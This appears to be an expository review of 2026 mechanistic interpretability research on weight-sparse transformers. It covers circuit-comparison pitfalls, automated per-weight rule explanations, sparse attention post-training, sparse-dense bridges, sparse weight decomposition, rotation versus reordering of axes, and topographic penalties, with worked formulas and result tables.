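Researchers also compare circuits between models, for instance to find out whether a sparse model works like a dense one. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, July 2026) examines how far the results of such comparisons depend on the method. Sheng and Fu trained eight-layer transformers with about 416 million weights, either dense or with 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the weights at zero. The sparsest kept one weight in ten, compared with one in 1,000 in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

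The models were trained to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Four tasks, such as proving "p and q" from p and q, required a single rule. Five others, such as proving "(p and q) or r", required a combination of rules. The models were then trained further on these five tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

Sheng and Fu extracted three kinds of circuit. A core circuit contains only the attention outputs and MLP neurons needed to preserve the prediction. An extended support graph includes the nodes that read, write and route information around them. A pruning graph, the closest to Gao and colleagues' circuits, is the smallest set tested that keeps the loss below a limit.

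To compare the dense model with the 75 per cent sparse one, they took the ten highest-scoring items from each and divided the number in both lists by the number in either. Two lists that share eight of their ten items score 0.67. These are the averages for proofs that both models solved:

| Items compared | Overlap | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads, with ties settled by head number | 0.666 | Not applicable |
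| Attention heads, with ties settled at random | 0.028 | Not applicable |
| Groups of connections of the same type | 0.163 | 0.155 |

The high overlap between attention heads came almost entirely from ties. Many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties in numerical order, so it tended to pick heads with the same numbers in both models. A separate analysis that scored individual weights had no ties at the cut-off, and the overlap between heads was 0.006, about the level expected by chance.

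The models may still solve the tasks the same way, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary and two models can use the same method in heads with different numbers. Comparing the groups of connections is fairer because they depend on the layer and type of the nodes rather than their numbers. The overlap between groups was also close to chance for this pair of models, though it exceeded the average random baseline at the other sparsity levels.

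Even repeated circuit extractions from one model can look more consistent than they are. The overlap between groups of connections was 0.78 to 0.80, but the random baseline at 75 per cent sparsity was 0.75 to 0.77. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report their random baseline, rule for ties, type of circuit and loss limit.

Comparisons of circuit size were more stable. Sheng and Fu started reinforcement learning from models trained on single-rule tasks, combined tasks, or a curriculum that moved from one to the other. The ranking of the three by circuit size stayed the same when they repeated the core extraction. In the other two graphs, it also stayed the same when they represented queries and keys separately instead of together. However, the ranking for the pruning graph changed when they raised the loss limit from 0.04 to 0.08, so a comparison at one limit may not hold at another.

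They also found evidence that some extracted nodes do what their place in the circuits suggests. "Bridge" nodes belong to the core circuit for a combined task but not to the core circuits for the single rules it combines. Removing them from the 75 per cent sparse model after reinforcement learning cut accuracy on the combined tasks from at least 97.5 per cent to between 29.5 and 94 per cent, depending on the task. Accuracy on the single-rule tasks stayed at 99.5 per cent or higher.

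The number of bridge nodes is harder to interpret. Models that started from the curriculum improved most on combined tasks and had the largest share of bridge nodes, but this pattern is based on two training settings. Of those two, the setting with the larger improvement (31 points, compared with 25) had the smaller share of bridge nodes (16 per cent, compared with 34).

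## Explaining single weights in sparse models

A circuit found for one task reveals little about what its weights do on other text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, by Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim, starts from a single weight instead of a task and examines when that weight matters across the whole range of a model's training text. Marin-Llobet described the goal as being able to write, for each weight, a short piece of code that predicts when it matters. This description appears in a note that Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) published in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* while the project was under way.

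Removing one weight at a time leaves the rest of the model intact, which avoids most of the faithfulness problems of pruned circuits. However, it can miss weights that have backups elsewhere in the model.

### From a deleted weight to a written rule

The procedure is automatic, because even a small sparse model has tens of thousands of nonzero weights. For each weight, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on a body of text, then set the weight to zero and run it again.
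2. At every token, compare the original prediction $p$ with the new one $p'$ using the KL divergence, $\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{p'(v)}$, where $v$ runs over the possible next tokens. It is zero if the predictions are identical and grows as they move apart.
3. Collect the most affected tokens until they account for 90 per cent of the total divergence.
4. Show these tokens to a language model, with eight tokens of context on either side, and have it write a Python function that returns true or false for any token.
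5. Repeat the request 100 times, keep the function with the best score, and score it again on new text.

The proposed explanation for one weight in OpenAI's sparse Python model is the rule "the token is `import` or `from`". Restoring the weight only at those tokens recovers nearly all of its effect on the loss.

Most of the rules are about this simple. They check whether the current token is on a short list, is a digit, or is a fragment of a word. Some also check the token before or after, but few use tokens more than two or three positions away.

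### Scoring a rule

A good rule has to cover the places where the weight matters and leave out the places where it doesn't. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim test this by removing the weight from some tokens and keeping it at others. Let $\ell_0$ be the loss of the intact model and $\ell_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight removed everywhere. For a rule $f$, let $\ell_f$ be the loss when the weight is present only where the rule holds, and $\ell_{\neg f}$ the loss when it is present only where the rule does not hold. Then

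$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\ell_f - \ell_0}{\ell_\varnothing - \ell_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{\ell_{\neg f} - \ell_0}{\ell_\varnothing - \ell_0},$$

$$\text{score} = \min(\text{recovery},\; 1 - \text{inverse}).$$

For example, suppose the four losses are as follows:

| Where the weight is present | Loss |
|---|---|
| Everywhere | 2.000 |
| Nowhere | 2.010 |
| Only where the rule holds | 2.002 |
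| Only where the rule does not hold | 2.009 |

Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010. Keeping it where the rule holds leaves 0.002 of that increase, so the recovery is 1 − 0.002/0.010 = 0.8. Keeping it everywhere else leaves 0.009, so the inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 0.9, which is 0.8, and the rule passes the bar of 0.75. (Real effects are much smaller. They run from a little over 0.001 down to less than 0.000001.)

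A rule must also hold on at least one token and at most half of them. Without this limit, the rule "always true" would score perfectly, because keeping the weight on every token gives a recovery of 1 and the opposite rule, which keeps it on none, gives an inverse of 0.

The coverage limit is the main guard against rules that are too broad, although Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim attribute that role to the inverse. If removing a weight at one token affected the loss only at that token, the two partial increases in loss would add up to the full one. Recovery and inverse would then always sum to 1, so each could be calculated from the other. Attention lets a change at one token affect later ones, so the sum can differ from 1, but in the published examples it's usually close, with values of 0.79 and 0.19 for one weight and 0.94 and 0.07 for another.

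The limit of one half is generous, but a rule can't pass by luck alone. A rule that picks a random 40 per cent of tokens will recover about 40 per cent of the effect and score about 0.4, so under this limit a random rule's expected score is at most 0.5. Choosing the best of 100 rules makes a high score by luck more likely, so the test on new text is important.

A weight that helps in some places and hurts in others causes a different problem. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found that such weights are typical in a dense one-layer transformer. They studied "virtual" weights, which combine several of the model's matrices into direct connections between, for example, an input token and a possible next token. The largest connection from the token "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the connection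 makes the prediction worse whenever it has an effect.

Suppose a weight lowers the average loss by 0.0012 through the tokens a rule selects and raises it by 0.0002 through the others, for a net effect of 0.0010. Keeping the weight only where it helps gives a lower loss than the intact model's, so the recovery is 1.2 and the inverse is −0.2. The rule passes easily, but it omits the tokens where the weight does harm. One weight in a sparse model, with a rule about the word "as", has almost exactly these figures, 1.22 and −0.22. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim generally treat recoveries above 1 as numerical noise in weights with tiny effects. That's probably right for many of them, but mixed effects like these could explain some.

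### How many weights pass

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied the method to four models: OpenAI's sparse Python model, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's replication on short stories, and Pythia-70m, a dense model with more varied training text. They sampled nonzero weights at random from the MLP layers.

They divided each body of text into 12 slices. The language model wrote its rules from the first slice. Another slice provided a single test on new text, and the remaining ten provided a stricter one. A rule counts as robust if its average score across those ten is at least 0.75 and clearly above the noise.

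| Model | Same text | One new slice | Robust over ten slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Python model, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Short stories, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Short stories, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two short-story models give the fairest comparison because they share a design and training text. The sparse model's rate is only 1.6 times the dense model's on the text used to derive the rules, but more than six times as high on the robust measure. The dense models had more scores near 0.5, which even a random rule can reach, and their rules that had succeeded by chance failed on new text. The rules were about as short in the dense short-story model as in the sparse one, so longer explanations don't account for the gap.

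The stricter test may not be the only reason for the fall from 35.3 to 15.0 per cent in OpenAI's model. The standard errors of these figures, 3.9 and 1.7 percentage points, are about what samples of 150 and 440 weights would give, so the two figures may come from different samples. If so, the two columns aren't directly comparable for this model.

The study's abstract gives 12 to 31 per cent as the share of weights in the sparse models that have a single short description, which matches none of the columns. The nearest figure is in the introduction, which reports rates of up to 20 to 30 per cent for weights with a large effect on the loss. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones, which are the rates for one new slice. The robust rates of 15.0 and 9.6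 per cent are the best summary because they depend least on which text was in the test.

### Why weights with larger effects do better

Weights whose removal changes the loss by at least 0.0001 are the easiest to explain. Roughly a quarter of them are robustly interpretable in the sparse models. The dense short-story model has few weights with effects this large, and the Pythia sample contained none.

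Part of the reason is measurement error. Recovery divides one small difference in loss by another, so an error of 0.000001 shifts the result by only 0.01 if the weight's effect is 0.0001, but by 1 if the effect is 0.000001. A dense model spreads its computation over many more weights, so measurement error is more likely to hide each one's effect. Some dense weights may therefore have a simple function that this method can't detect. But measurement error doesn't explain the whole difference, because Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that the sparse models also do better in comparisons of weights with similar-sized effects.

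Even in the two sparse models, 85 and 90 per cent of the nonzero weights fail the test. The study still concludes that the "great majority" of parameters have an explanation, because it counts the zeros, which are trivial to explain because they do nothing. In a model with 99 per cent of its weights at zero, the interpretable nonzero weights are only about 0.15 per cent of the total. The zeros do make the model easier to read, but that is an effect of training and not a finding of this test.

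### How much the scores depend on the method

The ranking of the four models stayed the same with different pass marks, numbers of candidate rules and rule-writing language models, but the pass rates changed. Replacing the main rule writer, Gemini 3 Flash, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or GPT-4o changed the share of weights that passed by up to about 30 percentage points, and stronger rule writers found more passing rules. The pass rates therefore depend partly on the rule writer, and a newer one would probably raise them.

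Research on dense models gives good reason to check whether an explanation's score depends on how it was tested. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) examined automated scores for features from sparse autoencoders, which re-express a dense model's activations as a larger set of features. Usually, one language model describes each feature and another tests the description. The choice of text, examples, describing model and wording together explained more of the variation in scores than the type of autoencoder did. On three of the four scoring methods, the ten highest-scoring features from two random draws of examples overlapped about as little as chance would predict.

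Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's scores were more stable. About 85 to 90 per cent of the variation between weights in the sparse models persisted across the ten slices, compared with 47 per cent in Pythia. Their method has the advantage that each rule is a program, so a computer can apply it exactly and measure the loss without a second language model to interpret a vague description. However, they kept each rule fixed and changed only the test text. Van der Ben and colleagues also let the descriptions change with the examples, which is a harder test. A useful follow-up would be to write rules from a different slice and check whether they pick out the same weights.

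The choice of text may also have lowered the rate for OpenAI's model. Its training data aren't public, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used CodeParrot, a collection of ordinary Python code. The model predicts this code reasonably well, with a loss of 2.34, compared with 3.70 on English stories. But Lin and colleagues found that public Python datasets usually contain comments, names and strings with words the model never learned. These words made the model's neurons look uninterpretable, so the team simplified the code before labelling the neurons.

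### Several rules inside one neuron

One neuron in OpenAI's model is active mainly on numbers, but its obvious label, "detects digits", leaves out several narrower functions. The rules for its nine nonzero input weights distinguish between numbers with one, two and three digits, among other things.

A neuron in the sparse short-story model seems to detect verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced". It has 86 nonzero input weights, but 66 of them have effects too small to measure. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sorted the other 20 into five groups:

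| Apparent function | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Raise the activation on verbs of speech | 6 |
| Lower it on verbs of thought, such as "believed" | 3 |
| Lower it on "would" and "could" | 1 |
| Respond to commas and full stops | 7 |
| Respond to particular words or phrases | 3 |

The neuron's activation adds up all these influences, so it can't show that the neuron actively excludes verbs of thought. Explaining the weights individually does show this, which is a gain over a label for the whole neuron. The groups are partly a matter of judgement, though. The rule for "would" and "could" has a recovery of only 0.27, well below the pass mark, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim keep it because it fits the functions of the neighbouring weights.

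They also examined the two neurons that detect quotation marks in Gao and colleagues' string-closing circuit. The weights that bring in the double and single quotes scored 0.99 and 0.98. These scores agree with the circuit analysis but don't rely on its pruned model. Some other weights into the same neurons had no good rule, with scores as low as 0.

Another weight in the string-closing circuit makes the model less likely to close a string too early. A quotation mark can open or close a string, and it's impossible to tell which from the token alone. The best rule scored −0.98 when rules could refer only to the current token, and 0.83 when they could also refer to tokens up to eight positions back. The weight was the same in both cases, so a failed test may only mean that the rules were too limited.

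Even the wider rules can't easily express properties such as "this phrase refers to a person" or track something across a long passage. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore describe their rates as a lower bound on what the method could find. That's reasonable given the limits of the rule language, but the rules that pass predict when a weight matters and don't explain what it computes. The test text also came from the same source as the text used to derive the rules.

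### Attention and embeddings

The pass rates cover only the MLP layers. The appendix shows one attention weight from OpenAI's model with a readable rule, but a single chosen example doesn't show how common such weights are.

Attention weights may well be harder to explain this way. A good rule for a query or key weight may have to mention both the token that attends and the one it attends to. In the string-closing circuit, the opening quote can be dozens of tokens back, but the rule writer sees only eight tokens of context.

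Weights in the embedding matrix should be easier to explain in one respect, because each belongs to a single token and has a direct effect only where that token appears. Attention can still carry that effect to later tokens, so a rule based only on the embedded token would miss the weight's effects on later tokens.

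## Making already trained transformers easier to read

At the end of the BIMT paper, Liu and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning could make an existing language model readable. Training a weight-sparse transformer from scratch is very expensive, and studying the resulting model doesn't necessarily explain how the dense one that people already use works. Researchers have since tried making a trained model's attention sparser, pairing the model with a sparse one, and rewriting its weight matrices, but none of these methods takes connection length into account.

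### Fewer links between tokens

Softmax can make an attention share tiny but never zero, so a person tracing information through a dense model can't rule out any link between tokens. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave each link a gate that can close completely. The gate $G_{ts}$ between tokens $t$ and $s$ is either 0 or 1, and its chance of being open depends on the query and key that also determine the attention share $A_{ts}$:

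$$P(G_{ts} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-q_t \cdot k_s}}, \qquad \Delta h_t = W_O \sum_s G_{ts}\, A_{ts}\, v_s .$$

The gate opens 98 per cent of the time when the dot product is 4 and 2 per cent of the time when it is −4. The method doesn't rescale the remaining shares to add up to one, so a head can close all its gates and copy nothing, much as it can with an attention sink.

The penalty is the expected number of open gates. It counts activations (the links between tokens) and leaves the weight matrices as dense as before. It penalises a link to the previous token as much as a link to one 500 tokens back, so it doesn't encourage token locality.

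Draye and colleagues did not fix the strength of the penalty in advance. They fixed the highest prediction loss they would accept, $\tau$, and minimised

$$\sum_{\text{layers}} \mathbb{E}\,[\text{open gates}] + \lambda\,(\ell_{\text{pred}} - \tau),$$

adjusting $\lambda$ during training. When the loss is above the target, $\lambda$ rises and prediction counts for more. When the loss is below the target, $\lambda$ falls and training closes more gates. A further term keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original.

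| | GPT-2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Length of training passages | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| What fine-tuning changed | All weights | Small matrices added to the weights |
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.24 |
| Loss after | 3.501 | 2.287 |
| Links kept | 0.22% | 0.44% |

The abstract's phrase "without sacrificing performance" is nearly accurate. The targets allowed a slightly higher loss than the original models had, and perplexity rose by about 2 per cent for GPT-2 and 5 per cent for OLMo. OLMo's scores on standard benchmarks changed little. The passages were short, though, especially for GPT-2, which has a context window of 1,024 tokens. Over 64 tokens a head has 2,080 possible links, so 0.22 per cent is about five links in the whole passage. Draye and colleagues leave open how well the method would work on tasks that need dense or long-range attention.

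A toy model for adding two-digit numbers shows how much easier sparse attention can be to read. An ordinary transformer with one head per layer spread information about each digit over all positions. With the sparsity penalty, each digit of the answer attended to the matching input digits in the first layer, and in the second layer it attended to the carry only when there was one.

To compare circuits in the language models, Draye and colleagues ranked heads and links by how much patching each one changed the model's preference for the right answer. They added heads and links from the top of the ranking until they accounted for 90 per cent of that preference. On a prompt that repeats a string of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 of its 144 heads, while the ordinary GPT-2 needed 61. On more standard tasks, the ordinary models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads as the sparse ones and 5.4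 to 97 times as many links.

The penalty would probably reduce the number of links even if the model hadn't become simpler. The drop in heads is more informative because the penalty isn't based on the number of heads. However, each of these circuits explains only one prompt. When Draye and colleagues ranked heads by their average importance over a whole task, the sparse GPT-2 needed more heads than the ordinary one to complete a range of years, such as "1363 to 13". They suspect that the sparse model uses different circuits for different prompts. If so, researchers can trace each answer more easily but have more mechanisms to learn.

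They also tried zero and mean ablation for each model and reported whichever gave the smaller circuits. Drori's results are a reason for caution, since the method that gives the smallest circuits may not be the most faithful.

Sparse attention also helps explain the connections in attribution graphs, where one feature's influence on another often passes through dozens of attention heads. The ordinary GPT-2 needed 16 times as many query-key pairs as the sparse one, and 3.4 times as many heads, to account for 90 per cent of the influence along a typical connection. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80 per cent of the influence from features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the ordinary model. Skipping closed gates, which contribute exactly nothing, cut the computation for each graph from hours to minutes.

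Barez and colleagues list the need to fine-tune a trained model as the main limitation of sparse attention. The training time is manageable, at roughly 14 days on one H100 processor for GPT-2 and eight for OLMo. A more basic problem is that fine-tuning changes the model, so a circuit in the sparse version may not exist in the original.

### A sparse model trained beside a dense one

Bridges avoid that problem by leaving the dense model unchanged. Gao and colleagues trained a weight-sparse transformer alongside an existing dense one and connected their residual streams before each attention layer and each MLP. The bridge at each point $i$ has an encoder $f_i$, which converts the dense model's activations $h_i^d$ into the sparse model's activations $h_i^s$, and a decoder $g_i$, which converts them back. Both maps are linear, except that the encoder keeps only its largest outputs.

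Training minimises the sparse model's ordinary prediction loss and three further terms. The first is the error of the conversions themselves, measured in both directions and scaled by the size of the activations. The other two run hybrids of the models and compare their predictions with the dense model's normal prediction $y^d$:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\!\left(y^d,\; S_i\big(f_i(h_i^d)\big)\right) + \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\!\left(y^d,\; D_i\big(g_i(h_i^s)\big)\right),$$

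where $S_i$ and $D_i$ stand for the rest of the sparse and dense models from point $i$ onwards. In the first sum, the dense model starts the computation and the sparse one finishes it. In the second, the order is reversed. These terms matter because a conversion error that looks small in the activations can still have a large effect on the prediction.

Ideally, any mixture of sparse and dense layers would give the dense model's predictions. A four-layer transformer has four attention layers and four MLPs, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible mixtures. The two sums include only the mixtures that switch between models once.

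Gao and colleagues then tested whether they could control the dense model through a channel whose meaning was clear in the sparse one. They pruned the sparse model to find a task's circuit and picked a channel $c$ by hand. They measured its activation $a_t$ on the original prompt and $a_t'$ on a version that requires the other answer. The bridge turns the difference into a change to the dense model's activations at each token,

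$$\Delta h_t^d = \alpha\,(a_t' - a_t)\, g_c ,$$

where $g_c$ is the bridge's row for channel $c$, corrected for the different scales of the two models. The strength $\alpha$ runs from 0, for no change, to 1.

| | Quotation marks | Colons |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | A string that opens with a double quote | Code that ends in `return True` |
| Meaning of the channel | Which type of quote opened the string | Whether the line began with a word such as `if` or `while` |
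| Steered towards | A string that opens with a single quote | `while True` |
| Effect on the dense model | The probability of a single quote rises steeply | The probability of a colon rises, but less steeply |

The quotation test is good evidence that the bridge found a direction the dense model uses to represent the type of quote. The colon test is weaker evidence, and Gao and colleagues interpret it as only a partial edit of what the dense model represents.

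Neither test shows that the dense model computes these properties the same way as the sparse one. Two models can match at every bridge and still work differently in between, although only one attention layer or MLP separates neighbouring bridges, which limits how far the models can diverge. Gao and colleagues report that largely the same tokens are hard for sparse and dense models to predict, which is indirect evidence that the two work alike.

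They call the results preliminary, and the sparse partner still takes a lot of compute to train. Training it only on texts that involve a behaviour such as deception or refusal would be one way to reduce this. It would then explain a small but important part of a frontier model.

### Splitting each matrix into two sparse ones

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, work directly on the trained weights. Their method, SWD, replaces a dense matrix $W$ with the product of two sparse ones:

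$$W \approx AB .$$

This places a row of new units between the matrix's inputs and outputs. Unit $i$ reads from the inputs that have nonzero entries in column $i$ of $A$, and writes to the outputs that have nonzero entries in row $i$ of $B$. For example, a 4 × 4 matrix of ones has 16 connections. A single unit that reads from all four inputs and writes to all four outputs computes the same outputs with eight connections.

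Most trained matrices have no such exact shortcut, so SWD looks for the best approximation with at most $K$ nonzero entries:

$$\min_{A,\,B}\; \mathbb{E}_h \left\lVert hW - hAB \right\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert A \rVert_0 + \lVert B \rVert_0 \le K ,$$

where $h$ runs over the matrix's inputs on a sample of text. Finding the true optimum is infeasible, so an algorithm from model compression improves $A$ and $B$ in turn, discarding the smallest entries as it goes.

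The sample text makes a large difference, because large errors in the weights do little harm if they fall in directions the model rarely uses. When Yan and colleagues cut the nonzero entries of a GPT-2 matrix to a quarter, the product had a relative error of 41.5 per cent, but the model's loss rose by less than 0.01. A version of SWD that used only the weights had a smaller error, 36.6 per cent, but a higher loss.

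Most of the experiments replaced one MLP matrix in each model: GPT-2 Small, three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. The main rivals were transcoders, which learn to reproduce an MLP computation through a set of features that are mostly inactive on any one token. On GPT-2, the methods compared as follows:

| Replacement | Tokens of text used | Rise in loss |
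|---|---|---|
| SWD, half as many nonzero entries | 16,384 | 0.0009 |
| SWD, a quarter as many | 16,384 | 0.0083 |
| Transcoder, 3,072 features | 2.05 million | 0.0005 |
| Transcoder, 12,288 features | 2.05 million | 0.0010 |

On the largest Qwen model, SWD needed 2,048 tokens for about the same fidelity as transcoders trained on 67 to 134 million.

Yan and colleagues then looked for circuits among the new units. They ranked the units by their estimated contribution to the right answer, then tested each selection both by keeping only the selected units and by removing only those units. SWD matched the other methods' results with fewer connections on all the tasks they tried. Because they cut only one matrix and left the rest of the model running normally, these circuits lie within a single matrix and don't explain a whole behaviour.

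On the year-range task with zero ablation, the sparser SWD version needed 12,303 connections, while the smaller transcoder needed 184,320. The transcoder's total is exactly 48 features with 3,840 connections each, and SWD's is equivalent to about 16 average-sized units with 768 connections each. SWD therefore used about a third as many units, each with a fifth as many connections. The reduction in connections per unit follows directly from making the matrices sparse.

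As controls, Yan and colleagues factorised the GPT-2 matrix exactly in two ways that leave both factors dense. These versions needed more connections than SWD, but on some tasks they were competitive in the number of units. The results were also more mixed when SWD and a transcoder each replaced a whole MLP. SWD's clearest advantages are therefore that it needs little data and leaves fewer connections per unit to check. Even so, 768 connections is far too many for a person to read in the way they could read the string-closing circuit.

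Replacing a whole model is harder because the errors accumulate. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, which cut about 85 million weights to 26.8 million nonzero entries and gave a loss of 3.90. Fine-tuning only the nonzero entries reduced the loss to 3.44. A transformer they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens, while SWD used 21 million tokens.

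That comparison favours SWD because it excludes the text on which OpenAI had already trained GPT-2. The rival also represents OpenAI's weight-sparse models poorly, because it kept 32 per cent of its weights, was no wider than GPT-2, and had completed less than three-fifths of its training schedule. Removing the rival's circuits hardly reduced performance on two of the four tasks, whereas SWD's circuits mattered on all four. But the rival's circuits could contain only MLP neurons, and those two tasks (identifying an indirect object and completing a function's documentation) depend heavily on attention.

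There is less evidence that the new units are meaningful. A language model labelled six high-ranking units from the year-range circuit using text unrelated to the task. Four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, one to punctuation and one to species names. Yan and colleagues warn that the factorisation isn't unique. A different text sample, starting point or value of $K$ can produce different units, so a unit with a clear label may come from only one of several ways to divide up the same matrix.

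### Why the choice of axes matters

SWD's units still read from and write to the model's original neurons and channels. If a concept lies along a direction that mixes hundreds of channels, a unit needs hundreds of connections to represent it accurately. Any method that looks for structure in individual units has the same problem, including one that only reorders them.

Suppose two neurons carry two signals, $a$ and $b$, with activations

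$$h_1 = 0.71a + 0.71b, \qquad h_2 = 0.71a - 0.71b .$$

Both neurons carry both signals, even if we swap them. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one coordinate with only $a$ and another with only $b$. If the activations are instead $h_1 = a + 0.71b$ and $h_2 = 0.71b$, the two signals lie along directions that aren't perpendicular, so no rotation can separate them. A more general invertible map recovers them as $a = h_1 - h_2$ and $b = 1.41h_2$.

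In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested how language models separate syntax from meaning. They trained a matrix to divide a model's activations into coordinates for syntax, coordinates for meaning and a remainder. In one version the matrix could only reorder the coordinates, in another it could rotate them, and in the third it could be any invertible matrix, with a limit on how unevenly it stretched the space.

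The training data paired each sentence with a paraphrase and with a sentence that had the same grammar but different words. For example, "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" has the same grammar as "Artists paint through brushes in their hands when creating". For the syntax test, Saha and colleagues mixed one grammatical match with 70 paraphrases and checked whether the match was the nearest neighbour of the original sentence. If $p_{\text{syn}}$ and $p_{\text{sem}}$ are the success rates using the syntax and meaning coordinates, the selectivity is

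$$\frac{p_{\text{syn}} - p_{\text{sem}}}{p_{\text{syn}}} .$$

The score is 0 if both groups do equally well and 1 if the meaning coordinates never find the match. The test for meaning works the other way round.

| Model | Test | Reordering | Rotation | Any invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | Syntax | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| | Meaning | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Pythia, 410 million | Syntax | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
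| | Meaning | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | Syntax | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| | Meaning | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

With reordering alone, the larger Pythia's meaning coordinates identified the grammatical match two-thirds as often as its syntax coordinates did, but after a rotation that ratio fell to less than a sixth. Most of the gain on syntax came from allowing rotation, and allowing an invertible map added little more.

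A flexible enough map might create a separation that the model doesn't have. Saha and colleagues tested for this in other kinds of network. When they shuffled the labels for content and style in an image model, selectivity fell to about zero at all three levels. The method also correctly failed to separate an image's content from its category, since the content determines the category.

The language-model result is still weaker evidence than an ablation, because it shows that information about syntax and meaning occupies different directions, but not that the model uses those directions separately. Saha and colleagues did run ablations on recurrent networks, using two unrelated tasks. They scored each method by taking the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy and subtracting the larger of the two unintended ones, counting negative results as zero. In networks with the smooth, S-shaped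 activation function tanh, the score was 0.08 for the best reordering, 0.37 for rotation and 0.47 for an invertible map. In networks with softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, choosing individual neurons already gave 0.59.

### Rotating before swapping

Swapping units only reorders them, so a method that only swaps the units of a finished model is limited to the scores in the first column. It could shorten the connections of a trained GPT-2 without making any channel more specific to syntax or meaning. Those scores may be low partly because the search for the best reordering was imperfect, but rotation scores much higher.

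Swaps may still be useful in BIMT, which combines them with training. The L1 part of its penalty favours features that line up with individual units, like the rings in modular addition, so the swaps have specialised units to arrange. A dense model trained without such a penalty may have few specialised units.

The finding also applies more directly to the residual stream than to MLP neurons. Saha and colleagues measured a layer's output, averaged over the tokens of a sentence, and little in an ordinary transformer pushes single channels of the residual stream to have a meaning. An MLP applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, so individual neurons are more natural units. The softplus networks show that functions can align with neurons without any penalty, and the tanh networks show that this depends on the nonlinearity.

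The residual stream is also the easiest place to apply a rotation, because rotating it together with the matrices that read from and write to it leaves the model's outputs unchanged. This works with RMSNorm once its scaling factors are folded into the next matrix, since a rotation preserves the vector's size. One could therefore search for the rotation with the lowest wiring cost, then swap channels, and then fine-tune with a length penalty. MLP neurons can't be rotated this way, because rotating the inputs of a nonlinearity changes what it computes.

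Rotating the residual stream can't undo superposition, because it only replaces GPT-2 Small's 768 axes with 768 others. Giving each feature its own axis could require a larger space, such as the residual stream of a wider sparse model connected to the original by bridges.

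## Spatial maps and attention blocks as other forms of locality

A wiring cost encourages short connections between layers. Topographic methods instead encourage locality within a layer, by placing its units on a grid and training neighbouring units to behave alike. This need not make any weight zero. Two neighbours that read from every residual channel with identical weights would fully satisfy a topographic objective, but their wiring cost would be very high. A low wiring cost doesn't ensure that neighbours behave alike either, since two units with one short connection each could read from different channels and behave quite differently.

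*Beyond topography* (2025), a study of image networks, draws the same distinction and classes Jacobs and Jordan's 1992 networks under wiring. But the two kinds of locality overlap. In the 1992 networks, penalising long connections also gave adjacent units similar responses, probably because units close together have short connections to the same inputs.

Most topographic transformers are inspired by the brain's cortex, where nearby neurons tend to respond to similar things. Their maps may resemble the brain's and are often easy to visualise, but establishing what the units do requires an intervention, such as switching units off.

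### Smoothing the weights of the MLP layers

Deb, Deb and Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, trained language models with a penalty called TopoLoss. It applies to the first matrix of each MLP and leaves the attention projections, the embeddings and the second MLP matrix alone. The MLP's neurons sit on a rectangular sheet, so each input channel $i$ has a map $C_i$ of its weights to all the neurons. Shrinking the map to a third of its height and width and enlarging it again gives a blurred version, $C_i'$. Training rewards maps that blurring hardly changes:

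$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \tau \times \text{TopoLoss}, \qquad \text{TopoLoss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \cos(C_i, C_i') ,$$

where $N$ is the number of maps and $\tau$ sets the strength. The cosine similarity, $\cos(C_i, C_i')$, is the dot product of the two maps divided by the product of their lengths.

For example, suppose six neurons sit in a row, and blurring replaces each weight in the first three and the last three with its group's average. If one channel's weights are (3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0), blurring changes nothing and the similarity is 1. If the same weights are reordered as (3, 0, 3, 0, 3, 0), the blurred map is (2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1) and the similarity falls to 0.75. The L1 sum is 9 in both cases. A map with a weight of 3 to every neuron also has a similarity of 1, so a fully dense matrix can have the best possible TopoLoss.

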